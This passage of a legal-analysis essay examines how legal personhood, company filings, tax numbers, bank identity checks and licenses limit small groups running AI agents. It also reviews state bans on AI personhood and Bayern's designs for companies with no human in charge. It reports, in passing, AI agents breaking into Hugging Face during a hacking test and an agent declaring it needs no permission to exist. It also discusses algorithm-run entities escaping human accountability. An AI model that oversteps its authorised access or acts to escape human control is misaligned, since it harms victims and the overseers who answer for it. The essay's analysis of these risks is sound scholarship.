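# Legal personhood, licenses and bank accounts as limits on what small groups with AI can do

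## What the law asks of anyone who wants to act

Legal personhood is the status that lets someone own property, make contracts, sue, and be held responsible for wrongs in court. Every human being has it from birth, and so do companies, cities and, for some purposes, ships, but software does not. Until recently, this put few limits on small groups, because they ran short of labor and expertise long before they ran short of legal permission. AI agents are programs that pursue a goal by taking actions themselves, such as filing forms or making payments, with little supervision. With them, a few people can now get drafting, coding, research and customer service that once took a large staff, but they still can't get a legal identity from software that a registry, bank or court will accept.

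A gate is a step in acting lawfully that is open only to an identified person who can be held responsible for it afterwards. For example, opening a company's bank account requires such a person, but writing its website does not.

Suppose three people in Ohio, none of them a doctor, run a few hundred AI agents. They want to sell health advice online and change the state law that lets only physicians give some of that advice. The agents can write the advice, answer customers and draft the bill, but the three people must still meet the legal requirements for selling the advice and changing the law.

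### Personhood as a bundle

Lawyers mean something narrower by "person" than philosophers do. Bayern, in *Autonomous Organizations*, describes a legal person in private law as one that can make contracts, own property, sue, be sued, and employ others or work for them. A robot cannot formally buy a house, because it cannot hold the title or make the contract itself.

Scholars disagree about what ties these powers together. On the dominant view, which Liebman (2026) calls the orthodox theory in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, a legal person is whatever holds legal rights or duties, so almost anything could be one. Kurki objects in *Legal Personhood* that this explains in-between cases badly. Slaves in the American South before the Civil War, for example, were property for most purposes, yet prosecutors could charge them with crimes and they could appeal their convictions. Kurki's alternative,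 the bundle theory, treats personhood as a collection of separable powers and burdens, some of which a legal system can assign without the others. The theory doesn't specify how many powers make something a person, and the orthodox view is much easier to state. But the bundle theory is more useful for thinking about gates, because each gate tests for only one or two of the powers.

Kurki sorts the bundle of rights and responsibilities by comparing an infant with an adult. Nobody may own the infant, and she can own property and be party to a contract or lawsuit, but a representative must handle these affairs for her and she is not legally responsible for her conduct. The adult acts for herself, and courts can make her pay damages or send her to prison.

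Like the adult, a company can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued, and a court can fine it. But like the infant, it can act only through somebody else. A court can't jail it, and people can own it. A tool also has an owner, but it has none of a company's legal powers.

The law currently treats AI agents as tools. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed statutes to keep it that way, denying legal personhood to artificial intelligence, animals and the natural environment. Liebman points out that neither statute changes the personhood of corporations.

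### Who owes the money, and who acted

If the three sold their advice under their own names, each would risk everything he or she owns. A limited liability company (LLC), a US form whose owners set its internal rules by contract, limits that risk. Under the Delaware Code's *Limited Liability Company Act*, the company alone owes its debts, whether they come from a contract or an injury, and no member (owner) or manager owes them "solely by reason of being a member or acting as a manager." The Code of Virginia's *Virginia Limited Liability Company Act* also protects the people who organize a company and its other agents in the same way.

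Suppose a customer follows the service's advice about a drug dose, ends up in hospital and wins a judgment of $2 million. If the company has $40,000 and no insurance, the customer can collect only about $40,000. The three owners lose the money they put in but keep their houses.

The word "solely" limits this protection to liability that comes from being an owner, so people remain liable for their own wrongdoing. MGM Law's *The Delaware LLC is Not a Corporation* describes a similar rule for stockholders in Delaware corporations, who do not owe the corporation's debts merely because they hold its stock but may be liable for their own conduct. If one of the three told customers that a physician had checked the advice, knowing that none had, the LLC would give her little protection. The statute also lets members agree to owe some or all of the company's debts personally, and anyone who deals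 with a company that has little money can ask them to do so.

A company, once formed, still needs someone to act for it, and agency law governs how a person can do so. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006) summarizes judge-made law, and American courts often rely on it. It defines agency as a relationship of trust in which one person, the principal, agrees that another, the agent, will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents. A summary of US and English law on the Oxford Faculty of Law Blogs (2025) stresses that agency gives the agent the power to change the principal's legal relations.

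The extent of that power depends on what the principal has told people. Say the company makes one of the three its buyer and privately caps her at $5,000 an order. She has actual authority to place an order for $4,000, because she reasonably believes the company wants it, so the order binds the company. An order for $9,000 can also bind the company if she has apparent authority, meaning that the company's own words or conduct gave the supplier good reason to think she could place it. The company's complaint is then against her for exceeding her instructions. The company also owes damages for injuries its employees wrongfully cause in the course of their work.

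An AI agent is not an agent in this sense. *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (Bayern, 2016) quotes an official comment to the Restatement, which holds that a computer program can be neither principal nor agent. Programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them," and if one malfunctions in a way that nobody foresaw, its user is in the same position as the user of any other failed instrument. On that reading, when an AI agent orders $9,000 of computing time for the health service, the company has placed the order using a tool, so the question of the AI agent's authority does not come up. The comment dates from 2006 and describes programs "at present," so a court would have some room to treat newer software differently.

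The three live in Ohio but can form their LLC in Delaware. Under the internal affairs doctrine, a company's internal governance follows the law of the state where it was formed, wherever it operates. Delaware law would therefore determine who counts as a member and what the managers may decide. Ohio law would still determine who may give medical advice to people in Ohio. The company would ordinarily have to register in Ohio as well, although Bayern notes that firms often fail to do this, with little consequence except that they cannot sue in the state's courts until they register.

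### The steps that need a name

The three would meet these gates in roughly this order.

1. Formation filing. The Delaware Secretary of State asks for the company's name, the address of a registered office, and the name and address of a registered agent. The Delaware Code does not require the owners' names. One "authorized person" signs, electronically if she likes, and someone who signs for another need not show any proof of authority. The signature counts as an oath that the facts are true to the best of the signer's knowledge, under the penalties for perjury in the third degree. A manager who later finds a false statement in the certificate must promptly correct it.

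2. Registered agent. Delaware also wants somebody at a street address in the state to receive legal papers. A resident, another company or the LLC itself may serve, but not solely through a virtual office or a mail-forwarding service. A firm that serves more than 50 entities must generally have a human officer, director or managing agent in its office during business hours. The three must give their registered agent the name, business address and telephone number of one human contact, and the agent may resign if they do not. A company that fails to replace an agent within 30 days of the resignation filing loses its certificate, and with it its legal existence. The Delaware Code tells agents to follow state regulations on verifying the identity of such contacts. The State of Delaware meanwhile tells visitors to its public list that it does not regulate registered agents, which is hard to square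 with the statute.

3. Tax number. The Internal Revenue Service asks for a "responsible party," a human being who controls the company, normally with that person's own taxpayer number. Whoever signs the application does so under penalty of perjury.

4. Bank account. The bank asks who the company is, who is opening the account and which humans own or control the business, because anti-money-laundering rules oblige it to run these know-your-customer checks. Knowingly lying to a bank to get an account can be a federal crime for the person who lies. The bank risks penalties of its own if its checks are poor.

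5. Card processing. A private firm decides whether the service can take cards. It wants the owners' identities and an account of what they sell, and it often wants an owner's personal guarantee as well. If the answers are false it can close the account and hold back money, and the guarantor owes whatever customers claw back.

6. Professional license. A state board asks an individual applicant for a degree, examination results and a clean record. None of the three has the degree. A board can revoke a license that someone obtained by lying, prosecutors can charge the liar, and practicing without a license is an offense in itself. Nobody can send a stand-in to the examination either. Under the Restatement, when the law does not allow a person to delegate an act, an agent's performance of it does not count.

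7. Lawsuit. A federal court asks for a plaintiff with an injury of its own and for a signature on every filing. The three may represent themselves, but the company needs a licensed lawyer. Whoever signs vouches for the basis of the claims, and the judge can penalize the signer if there is none. Being sued takes no such effort. In Delaware a plaintiff can serve the registered agent or a manager, and if diligent attempts fail, service on the Secretary of State is just as effective.

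8. Campaign registration. State election offices generally require a committee that raises or spends more than a set amount on a ballot measure to register and to name a treasurer. Paid lobbyists usually register under their own names. A false report exposes the committee to fines and can expose the treasurer or the lobbyist who signed it to personal penalties. Thresholds and sanctions vary a good deal between states.

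### Identity, qualification, and something to lose

These eight steps involve different legal demands, although all of them require a name.

The tax application and the bank both require an identity, so that somebody can find the person later. Delaware's requirement is rather indirect. The state knows the registered agent, and the registered agent knows one human contact. That contact can ask the company for the name of someone with access to its list of members and managers. An investigator could follow this trail to the three, but only if each holder of information has kept it honestly, and the state's public file need not contain their names. Elsewhere nobody checks identity. Bayern remarks that American officials do not check birth certificates when they record a deed to a house. Where the check is weak, a nominee, someone who lends a name while another person decides, can satisfy the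 requirement.

The medical board requires a professional qualification, as does a court that requires a company to have a lawyer. Among the law's requirements, this is the one where AI has most changed what people can do without a professional, yet the formal rule has changed least. The AI agents may give sound medical advice, but the board licenses only people who have passed the examination, so the three must hire a physician, limit themselves to work that needs no license, or get the law changed.

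The remaining requirement is a person with assets or liberty to lose. Personal guarantees and the oath on a filing both depend on this. Software cannot meet the requirement because it has no savings for a creditor to seize and no freedom for a judge to take away. Adding AI agents also doesn't give the people using them more to lose. Three people with AI agents can prepare a hundred formation filings in an afternoon and sign all of them, but the same three houses would back a hundred personal guarantees. A lender who notices this will give each guarantee less weight, but Delaware's formation filing includes no check of what the signer owns.

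Money helps with each of these demands. It pays for the physician and the lawyer, and it backs a guarantee. It can also pay for a nominee, though whether that is lawful depends on what the nominee signs.

There are four views on how far the gates limit a small group that no longer lacks labor or expertise. The first is that a human must always answer, however much of the work software does, because every gate leads back to somebody whom a court can make pay or send to prison. Bayern is among those who hold the second view, that a company can already run with no human in charge, since an LLC's internal agreement can give legal effect to a program's decisions. The third is that the gates burden the weak more than the strong, who can hire the professionals and buy the names that the weak have to do without. The fourth is a proposal to change the law so that it lets in AI-run companies, on conditions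 that leave anyone they harm with a person or fund to claim against.

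## The view that a human must always answer

The case for requiring a human to answer for harm is that the law discourages harm by threatening people with the loss of money or liberty. Software has neither to lose, so a law that made an AI agent owe the damages would threaten nobody.

Suppose the AI agent behind the Ohio health service were itself a legal person and gave the customer the wrong dose. The customer would win the same $2 million judgment, but against the agent, which would own only what the three chose to give it. Under an LLC, the three are still liable for their own lies. If the agent told the lie, they might escape that liability too, by arguing that they hadn't lied themselves. The customer could still accuse them of setting up the agent carelessly, but that is usually harder to prove.

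Bryson, Diamantis and Grant (2017), in *Of, For, and By the People*, argued along these lines after the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making advanced robots "electronic persons" that would pay for the damage they caused. They hold that a legal person must be able to know and use its rights, and must be subject to the sanctions that the law ordinarily applies to humans. They doubt that anyone could or should build a machine that meets the second condition. A legislature could still declare that the machine has duties, but that wouldn't give victims a way to enforce them. They warn that past experiments with new legal persons produced some that were accountable but had no money, and others that had plenty of money but were not accountable to anyone.

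Kalantry (2025), in *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, argues that requiring an AI to carry insurance or post a bond may not be enough. She says that nobody yet knows how much harm AI can do, so the bond may be too small, and that the developer will have more money than it sets aside for the AI. She also expects little from veil piercing, in which a court makes a company's owners pay its debts, because courts rarely allow it.

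Much of this also applies to ordinary companies, such as the LLC with $40,000. The usual answer is that a company has people in it who fear prison, lawsuits or angry shareholders. *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (AI Frontiers, 2026) accepts that answer but argues that AI agents may come to have something to lose as well. An agent with its own goals would need money and computing power to pursue them, so a court that could take these away would have some hold over it. A human defendant is the safer choice for now because, as the article concedes, nobody has shown when such threats would change an AI system's behavior.

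The requirement also checks a small group that can use AI to do the work of a much larger one. When a company needed 300 employees to do something harmful, any of them might refuse, report it or face charges for their part. Three people with AI agents don't have to persuade a staff to cooperate. But if only humans can sign, guarantee debts and hold licenses, the three must take those risks themselves or persuade others to share them, and the physician they need can still refuse. This check is weaker for gates that need only a signature, such as the formation filing.

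### What the sponsors wanted

Four states have enacted laws that deny AI personhood: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023, Utah in 2024 and Tennessee in 2026. Their sponsors mostly gave reasons other than accountability. In the Idaho hearings that Liebman describes, Representative Tammy Nichols said the agriculture industry had brought her the issue because it feared legal rights for animals. She also wanted to stop groups from using personhood to block the use of natural resources. Her example involving AI was a planned brothel in Texas staffed by robots. Walt Brooks, the sponsor in Utah, talked about a river, an elephant and dairy cows. Bloomberg Law's *Conspiracy Theories Give a Boost to State Efforts to Tackle AI* reports that Cole Christensen of North Dakota blamed groups such as the World Economic Forum, which he said wanted to phase out legislatures.

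The sponsors of Tennessee's bill were at least thinking mainly about AI. *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (Tennessee House Republicans, 2026) cites companies with AI chief executives, chatbots running for office, and suicides among people attached to AI companions. But the sponsors justified the bill by appealing to the rights and dignity of humans, and did not mention who should pay for harm.

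Accountability features much more in the arguments for two bills that have not become law. Thaddeus Claggett of Ohio wants courts to say that a human did wrong, "not some machine that somebody hid behind," as Evans (2025) reported in *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood*. Cody Maynard of Oklahoma said that companies should not be able to shift the blame for accidents onto AI, according to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. Nichols also gave individual accountability as one of her reasons when Kalantry emailed her later, but her reply is weak evidence of what Idaho's legislators had in mind in 2022.

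### What the four laws do

Under the Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023), AI, nonhuman animals, environmental elements and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood." Its only other sentence preserves the personhood of corporations and other entities that Idaho law recognized before July 1, 2022. Nichols added that sentence in a revised bill, apparently because a corporation is arguably an inanimate object.

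Neither sentence restricts who may manage a company. An LLC that lets an AI agent make every decision is still an LLC, and Idaho recognized LLCs well before 2022. The clause would not clearly protect a kind of entity invented later, such as the AI-managed company that a 2026 draft bill in Delaware would create. Liebman cites an article by Linda Halsey that goes further and argues that the ban already conflicts with the personhood of companies operated through AI.

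The Utah Code is more thorough about personhood but doesn't restrict management either. It bars courts, the legislature, local legislative bodies, and agencies that make rules or decide cases from granting or recognizing legal personhood in AI. It defines legal personhood as the rights and obligations of an individual or of any other kind of person, so an AI system can have neither a human's legal status nor a corporation's. But when Utah registers a company whose decisions come from software, the company holds the rights, and the state has not recognized the software as a person.

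An early version of North Dakota's *House Bill No. 1361* would have barred new grants of personhood to corporations and government bodies as well as AI, though it preserved the status of existing ones. In March 2023, a Senate committee considered an amendment that replaced the ban with a definition. Under the bill as enacted, the word "person" in the state's code covers individuals, organizations and government bodies but not AI. This definition does not apply where the context requires otherwise. Because "organization" includes an LLC, a company remains a person whoever runs it.

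Tennessee's bill also became narrower. As introduced, it would have defined "life" and "natural person" too, but LegiList's *SB 837* records that the Senate cut the bill in April 2026 to a statement that "person" in the state's code does not include AI, software, computer hardware or any type of machine. The Senate passed it 26 to 6 and the House 93 to 2, and FastDemocracy's *HB 849* lists it as Public Chapter 781. The sponsors had complained of AI chief executives, but the shortened text has no rule about who may be a chief executive.

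The four laws may still keep AI out of management indirectly. *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* (Rhee, 2025) says that US law requires a corporation's managers to be human but lets other legal persons manage noncorporate firms. Software that isn't a legal person can't formally manage either kind of firm. But this was already true before the four laws, and a human manager can still adopt whatever the software recommends.

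The difference between a ban and a definition also explains why published counts of these laws vary. Liebman counts two, Idaho's and Utah's, because North Dakota's only guides the reading of other statutes. Tennessee's would fail his test for the same reason. SAN counted three before Tennessee acted. AI Frontiers counts four and describes them all as bans on AI personhood. That is too strong for North Dakota's and Tennessee's, because defining a word in the code doesn't on its face forbid a court to recognize an AI system as a person for purposes outside the code.

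### Ohio's attempt to reach the company

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, as Claggett introduced it, would also bar AI systems from serving as officers, directors or managers, or in any similar role, in any legal entity, and any attempt to appoint one would be void. An AI system could not own or control property, including financial accounts and digital assets. Anything it earned would belong to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating it. It presumably couldn't be a member of an LLC either, because a member's interest is property.

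This is much closer to the view that a human must always answer, but it could still let people avoid liability. The bill makes harm the responsibility of "the owner or user who directed or employed the AI," and a company can be the owner. The customer with the $2 million claim might therefore have only the same LLC to sue, with its $40,000. The customer could hold the three personally liable by piercing the veil, but would have to prove, for example, that they had deliberately underfunded the company to avoid paying damages, or had used its structure to deflect liability. The bill also doesn't define "user," so the three could argue that the customer was one.

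Its bar on AI managers has gaps too. A human director could approve everything an AI agent proposed without breaking the rule. Since the three formed their LLC in Delaware, they could also argue that Delaware law, not Ohio's, determines who may manage it.

The bill's duty of supervision might limit the three people more than having to sign a formation filing does. Owners would have to properly oversee any AI whose output could reasonably be expected to affect people's welfare, property or public safety, and inadequate supervision could count as negligence. Three people can't read everything that a few hundred agents tell customers, so each agent they added would increase their company's legal risk.

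Evans reports a dispute over whether Ohio needs new liability rules. TechNet, a trade group whose members include leading AI firms, said product liability law already covers negligent or defective design. Cory Scott, who heads a cybersecurity center at Cleveland State University, answered that those laws generally don't cover software because it isn't tangible property. If he is right, a victim of faulty software has a harder case against its developer than TechNet suggested. California has addressed part of the problem without legislating on personhood. Kalantry notes that under its law, defendants sued over harm caused by an AI can't argue that the AI acted autonomously. That rules out the excuse Claggett complains about, but an insolvent company still couldn't pay.

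Claggett promised in November 2025 to amend his bill and tighten its definition of AI, which Scott said would cover spellcheck. The bill was not law on September 1, 2026, when AI Frontiers listed the enacted statutes, and it will lapse unless the legislature passes it before the session ends this year. Oklahoma's House passed Maynard's bill by 94 to 2 in March, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, but it was not on the September list either, so it had apparently stalled. The bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri that copied Utah's list of excluded entities were also missing from the September list. AI Frontiers describes Wisconsin's bill, which was much like Ohio's, as having failed. AI Frontiers counts twelve states with such bills since 2022, while The Regulatory Review counted "at least nine" earlier in the year.

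### Whether these laws come too early

Alexander and Simon (2025), in *Ohio’s AI personhood ban risks outlawing the future*, object that Ohio's bill declares every AI system nonsentient, including any built later. They argue that whether a machine can feel is a question of fact that science hasn't settled and a legislature can't decide by vote. The Regulatory Review cites a survey of 582 AI researchers whose median estimate was a 25 to 30 percent chance that AI will have some form of inner experience within a decade. If it does, a state could be denying rights to something that can suffer.

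This is a good objection to the sentence about sentience, but not to the rest of the bill. A human can answer for what an AI system does whether or not the system feels anything. Alexander and Simon themselves point out that the law can deny personhood to animals without denying that they have feelings. Norm Thurston, a Utah representative, said in the hearings there that a state can protect animals from inhumane treatment without giving them the rights of a person. A state could treat AI the same way. None of the four enacted laws contains a finding about consciousness, and Ohio could drop the one in its bill while keeping the rules on management and liability.

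The timing still matters, because Idaho and Utah have barred their courts from recognizing an AI system as a person before the legislature does. A later legislature can repeal either law, but it may never take up the question. The Regulatory Review suggests a ten-year sunset clause, which would force a new vote and still prevent companies from blaming their software in the meantime. Supporters of the laws would seem to give up little by accepting the clause.

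### Acts that pass no gate

A harder problem for this view is that gates limit only lawful action. Software can break into a computer without a license or a registered agent. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI had to answer for the agents because they had a known owner, and Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation of the company.

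Liability can discourage unlawful acts when a victim can trace the software to an owner with assets to lose. It does little when the owner is unknown or bankrupt, and stricter rules for registering companies would not help, because the wrongdoer never has to register one.

Supporters can reply that most people who break the law still want something from it afterwards. A thief who buys a house with stolen money needs a court to protect the title. Nor can a break-in produce a medical license or change a statute, so the three in Ohio could not get a new rule on who may give medical advice by hacking. If so, gates limit what a group can own, sell and enforce in the open. They give much less protection against a group that only wants to destroy something, or one that can keep and spend its money without a bank.

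## The view that companies can already run without a human in charge

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that American law doesn't require a company to have a human in it. The view that a human must answer for every company assumes that there is always one. Bayern starts from the operating agreement, the contract in which an LLC's members set its internal rules. His *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* gives the example of a business whose owners' pay depends on a formula that software runs and no human fully understands. The owners are bound by the result if their agreement makes it binding. Bayern reasons that an agreement could also bind the company to a program's output on what to buy, whom to hire and when to sue.

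Members can normally amend the agreement, though, so they can take back any power it gives a program. Bayern therefore looks for ways to leave no one able to amend it.

### A company with no members

*Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern 2019) sets out four steps for creating a company that runs without a human in charge. Suppose one of the three people in Ohio wants the health service to carry on without any of them.

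1. She forms a new LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She has the company adopt an operating agreement under which it does whatever a particular program decides.
3. She transfers the program to the company, along with the computers it runs on and any intellectual property that covers it.
4. She withdraws, which leaves the company with no members.

The company remains the legal person, but its own rules now commit it to the program's decisions. The program needn't be intelligent, as long as someone can prove in court what it decided. The company also needs some way of getting a lawyer, because it can lose a lawsuit by default if it doesn't respond. Bayern suggests keeping a lawyer on retainer from the start, with authority only to defend the company.

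The one objection to the second step, which Bayern takes from Lauren Scholz's work, is that an agreement that defers to software may be too indefinite for a court to enforce. He answers that courts enforce much vaguer contracts, and that the founder can make this one as precise as she needs to. Most of the dispute is about the fourth step, because LLC statutes generally provide for a company to end when it loses its last member.

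More than twenty states base their LLC laws on the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act (RULLCA), a model statute. Under RULLCA, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern's construction works only if this is a default rule that the operating agreement can replace. RULLCA lists the rules that an agreement may not change, and the 90-day rule is not among them. The founder could therefore write an agreement that extends or removes the period. New York allows 180 days "or such other period" as the operating agreement provides. Virginia's statute is the most favorable to Bayern, since it lets an LLC begin with no members and sets no default time limit for replacing the last one.

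Legislatures wrote some of these provisions so that lawyers could form "shelf" companies in advance and keep them, without members, until a client needs one. Bayern concedes that a shelf company is different from a business that software runs indefinitely. He argues that a legislature that provided for companies without members can't have thought them impossible. That is fair, but it doesn't show that any legislature meant to let such a company trade for years.

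If a court held that the 90-day rule applied anyway, the company would be dissolved but would continue to exist while it wound up. Winding up can last for years, and non-members can carry it out. Bayern notes that a program could control this stage too. But a company that is winding up is supposed to be settling its affairs, so the arrangement would be of little use to a health service that wants new customers.

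### Two companies that own each other

For states that require an LLC to have a member, Bayern proposes using another LLC. The founder forms two LLCs, A and B, and gives each an operating agreement that requires it to follow the program's decisions. She then has A admit B as a member and B admit A, and withdraws from both. Each company now has the other as its only member, so the 90-day period never starts.

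This requires a statute that lets one LLC be a member of another, as is common, and that doesn't restrict circular ownership. Delaware's corporation statute restricts it by denying a vote to a corporation's shares when they are owned by a second corporation that the first controls. Otherwise, directors could use those shares to keep themselves in office. Bayern says the typical LLC statute has no such rule, and that neither company would need to vote in the other anyway.

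One weakness of the arrangement is that, by default, a sole member can rewrite its LLC's operating agreement. A program that controlled A could therefore use A's membership to change the rules of B, including any limits the founder had put on the program. Under RULLCA, she could prevent this by making every amendment depend on a condition or an outsider's approval. The two companies also depend on each other. If the state dissolved A for failing to keep a registered agent, B would lose its only member once A finished winding up.

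Bayern also describes a company that keeps its human members but gives them no practical power. A founder could pay 1,000 strangers a small sum each to become members, and require 990 of them to agree to any change. If she also paid 20 of them to always vote no, at most 980 could ever agree. Four supporters of the project could get much the same result by requiring unanimity and contracting not to interfere. This version is harder to challenge under the statute because the company plainly has members. It is still vulnerable because a member may ask a court to dissolve a deadlocked LLC, although courts rarely grant the request.

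Bayern accepts that a legislature could close all of these routes, and that a state could still regulate such a company, sue it or dissolve it.

### Whether courts would block it

Matt Scherer argues that an LLC stops being an LLC when its last member leaves. He cites New York's statute, which defines an LLC as an organization "of one or more persons," and statutes based on RULLCA, which refer to companies run by either members or managers. In a 2019 essay, Bayern replies that New York's definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires," and that the same statute allows for a period without members. RULLCA defines a member-managed LLC as any LLC that is not manager-managed, so a company can count as member-managed without having a member.

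These are good answers to an argument from definitions. The more serious worry is that a court would find the result absurd and refuse to read the statute that way. Bayern responds with an example in which a robot's LLC buys a house for $350,000, and the neighbors find out and sue eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000. He asks what wrong the neighbors have suffered and what the court should do about it. Giving the house back to the seller, who has already been paid, would be unjust, and the state has no obvious reason to seize it.

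The example suits Bayern because the robot has harmed nobody. The customer who took the wrong dose on the health service's advice would be a more difficult opponent, since she has an injury and a reason to ask who set the company up. But proving that the company had dissolved would do her little good, because she would still be claiming against the same assets. She would do better to sue the founder for carelessly releasing the program, or to ask the court to pierce the veil. A judge could decide either claim without ruling on whether an LLC can exist with no members. So Bayern may well be right that courts would seldom strike such a company down, but the founder could still be liable after leaving it.

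Bayern also argues that the arrangement would be hard to challenge in practice. Operating agreements are private, so an outsider would have to discover the arrangement first, and the people behind it could change the documents or falsely name a member. This shows that the law would be hard to enforce, not that the company is lawful. Falsely naming a member would also require a human to be involved again.

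Bayern cites no case of a court ruling on such a company. John Nay, who runs the legal AI company Norm Ai, co-wrote a 2023 essay in *Science* with a similar thesis. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC*, summarize the essay as claiming that nothing in several states' law "clearly prevents" an AI agent from operating a company with no human in charge. The qualification "clearly" is right because no judge has tested the theory.

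### Why LoPucki calls it a danger

In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) accepts Bayern's construction and is alarmed by it. He thinks an algorithm can lawfully have exclusive control of most kinds of legal entity in most countries, not just American LLCs. He expects such entities to be most successful at crime, because they can't be arrested and don't fear punishment. A company would give the algorithm an identity it could use to hold money and hire people without revealing that it was software. The algorithm could also form more companies and put other algorithms in charge of them.

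LoPucki doubts that governments could stop companies from running without a human in charge. American states compete for incorporation fees, and a company that dislikes one state's rules can move its registration to another. Because companies would rather not be regulated, he expects this competition to end in "no meaningful regulation at all." States also don't know who controls the companies they register, so they can't tell which ones have no human controller. Bayern agrees in part. He says one willing state would be enough to allow such companies, because under the internal affairs doctrine the other states would respect its rules on how a company governs itself. In his 2019 essay, he leaves the dangers for another time.

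Later events partly support LoPucki's argument about competition. None of the four states that have denied personhood to AI has restricted who may manage a company, and Delaware has drafted a law that would admit AI-managed companies to a supervised trial. Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, described the law in November as still a proposal. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez defend it partly by arguing that the business would otherwise move offshore. They share LoPucki's premise that companies will go wherever the rules suit them, but they see it as a reason for Delaware to compete.

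The argument about crime is less convincing, because criminals can already use an ordinary LLC whose owners the state doesn't know. Removing the last member helps them only if investigators would otherwise have found that person. It may also make the company less useful, because there would be no human to name on an application for a tax number or a bank account.

### Manfred

On May 1, 2026, ClawBank, which builds financial tools for AI agents, announced that an agent called Manfred had formed its own company. *ClawBank AI Manfred forms its own US corporation and gets bank account* (Griffin, 2026) quotes ClawBank's developer, Justice Conder, as saying that to the company's knowledge no AI agent had "autonomously initiated and completed" such a formation before. ClawBank also said that Manfred had a tax number, a federally insured bank account and a crypto wallet. Gadget Review's *AI Agent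 Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet* quotes a post from the agent's X account, "I do not need permission to exist. I am the precedent," and treats ClawBank's statements as claims.

Each of these steps should have required a human, so the useful question is who that was.

The state filing comes first, because a company exists only once a state has registered it. Griffin names neither the state nor whoever signed the filing. The type of company is also unclear. Conder calls Manfred's company a corporation, while BlockEden.xyz's *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026), a blog post from a blockchain services firm, refers to an LLC. The rules on who can sign vary, but software does not obviously qualify anywhere. For example, the Ohio Revised Code's *Articles of organization* (2021) requires one or more "persons" to sign, and a statutory agent (Ohio's term for a registered agent) to accept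 the appointment in writing.

The reports describe getting the tax number more fully than any other step. According to BlockEden.xyz, Manfred completed the Internal Revenue Service's Form SS-4 online and received the number in seconds. The responsible party named on the form must be a human, so software cannot fill that role, and neither can another company if the business is private. Formation services work within the same rule. Stripe (2025), in the terms for its company-formation service Atlas, requires permission to use the founders' information to form the company and get its tax number. If Manfred's application was truthful, it must have named a human. But if the number really came in seconds, no official had time to ask whether that person controlled the company, so the rule depends on the honesty of whoever fills in the form.

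BlockEden.xyz says that Manfred provided the customer information that federal law requires for the bank account, but it doesn't say whose information it was, which banks have to know. Synctera, whose platform connects businesses with banks, tells its clients that they must verify each customer well enough to form a reasonable belief about the customer's true identity. Chase's *Get ready to open your business checking account* lists two forms of identification even for someone opening the account on the owner's behalf under a power of attorney. Federal insurance on the account protects deposits if the bank fails, and doesn't suggest that the government approved of Manfred.

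Most likely, Conder or someone else connected with ClawBank supplied a name and identity documents, and Manfred entered them. Griffin comes close to saying so, noting that US law still ties ownership and liability to people or registered entities and that a human developer is behind ClawBank. Otherwise, someone gave the IRS or the bank false information, or the bank failed to check. None of these possibilities would make Manfred a company without a human behind it.

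### Meow and the step that needs a person

Meow, a financial technology firm, has been much more open about the human's role. In *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company*, Arvanaghi (2026) announced on May 28 that a customer could form an LLC or other company in any US state, open a bank account for it, issue a card and send an invoice, all from one conversation with an AI agent. He added that each agent could run its own LLC.

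Four days later, Arvanaghi (2026) explained in *Business Banking Account for an LLC* how an agent opens an account. The agent signs up with a business email address, retrieves the passcode from the inbox, submits the company's details and names its owners. It then sends the human owner a link to Plaid, a firm that verifies identities. The owner spends about five minutes entering a Social Security number, photographing a driver's license and taking a selfie. Arvanaghi calls this "the one step that requires a human, by design, not by limitation." Meow gives the agent access to the account only after the owner has passed the identity check.

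The banks behind the service, Cross River Bank and Grasshopper Bank, must identify everyone who owns at least 25 percent of a company. If the three people in Ohio owned their LLC equally, the bank would have to check all three by name. When another LLC owns the company, the bank follows the chain of ownership until it reaches people.

That last rule is a problem for Bayern's paired companies, A and B. Because they own each other, tracing their ownership never leads to a human, so a careful bank would refuse the account or insist on identifying somebody who controlled the company. The company with no members would also fail, because it has no owner to send the link to. Of Bayern's three designs, only the one with powerless members would have people it could name to the bank, and the bank would still want to know who was in control.

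A founder could get around this by opening the account before she withdraws. While she was still the only member, she could truthfully name herself to the IRS and pass the bank's check. The IRS expects a company to report a new responsible party within 60 days of a change, but this company would have nobody to report. If it reported nothing, the IRS and the bank would still have the founder's name on file, and the account might stay open until the bank next reviewed its records.

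By default, Meow lets an agent see the account and prepare payments, but a human has to approve each one. The customer can remove the approval step and let the agent pay on its own. The Next Web's *Meow Technologies launches the first agentic banking platform for AI agents* reports that businesses can also set thresholds, so an online shop might let larger payments through than a law firm would. None of these settings changes who owns the company or whom the bank has identified.

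### Filling in forms, making decisions and answering for the result

In summer 2025, Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, told the state's AI commission that an AI agent probably couldn't start an LLC, because of the "human touches" in the state's corporate rules (GovTech, *Delaware AI Commission Approves Creating Agentic AI Sandbox*). Less than a year later, Meow was offering to form LLCs from a chat window. Whether she was wrong depends on what counts as starting a company.

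AI agents can fill in the forms needed to set up a company. doola (2026), a company-formation service, announced in April that an AI agent could collect the details for a Wyoming LLC in conversation and submit them, after which the founder follows a link to pay. Meow's service handles more of the process. These descriptions come from the firms themselves, but there is little reason to doubt them, since the forms are short and each is submitted for a human customer.

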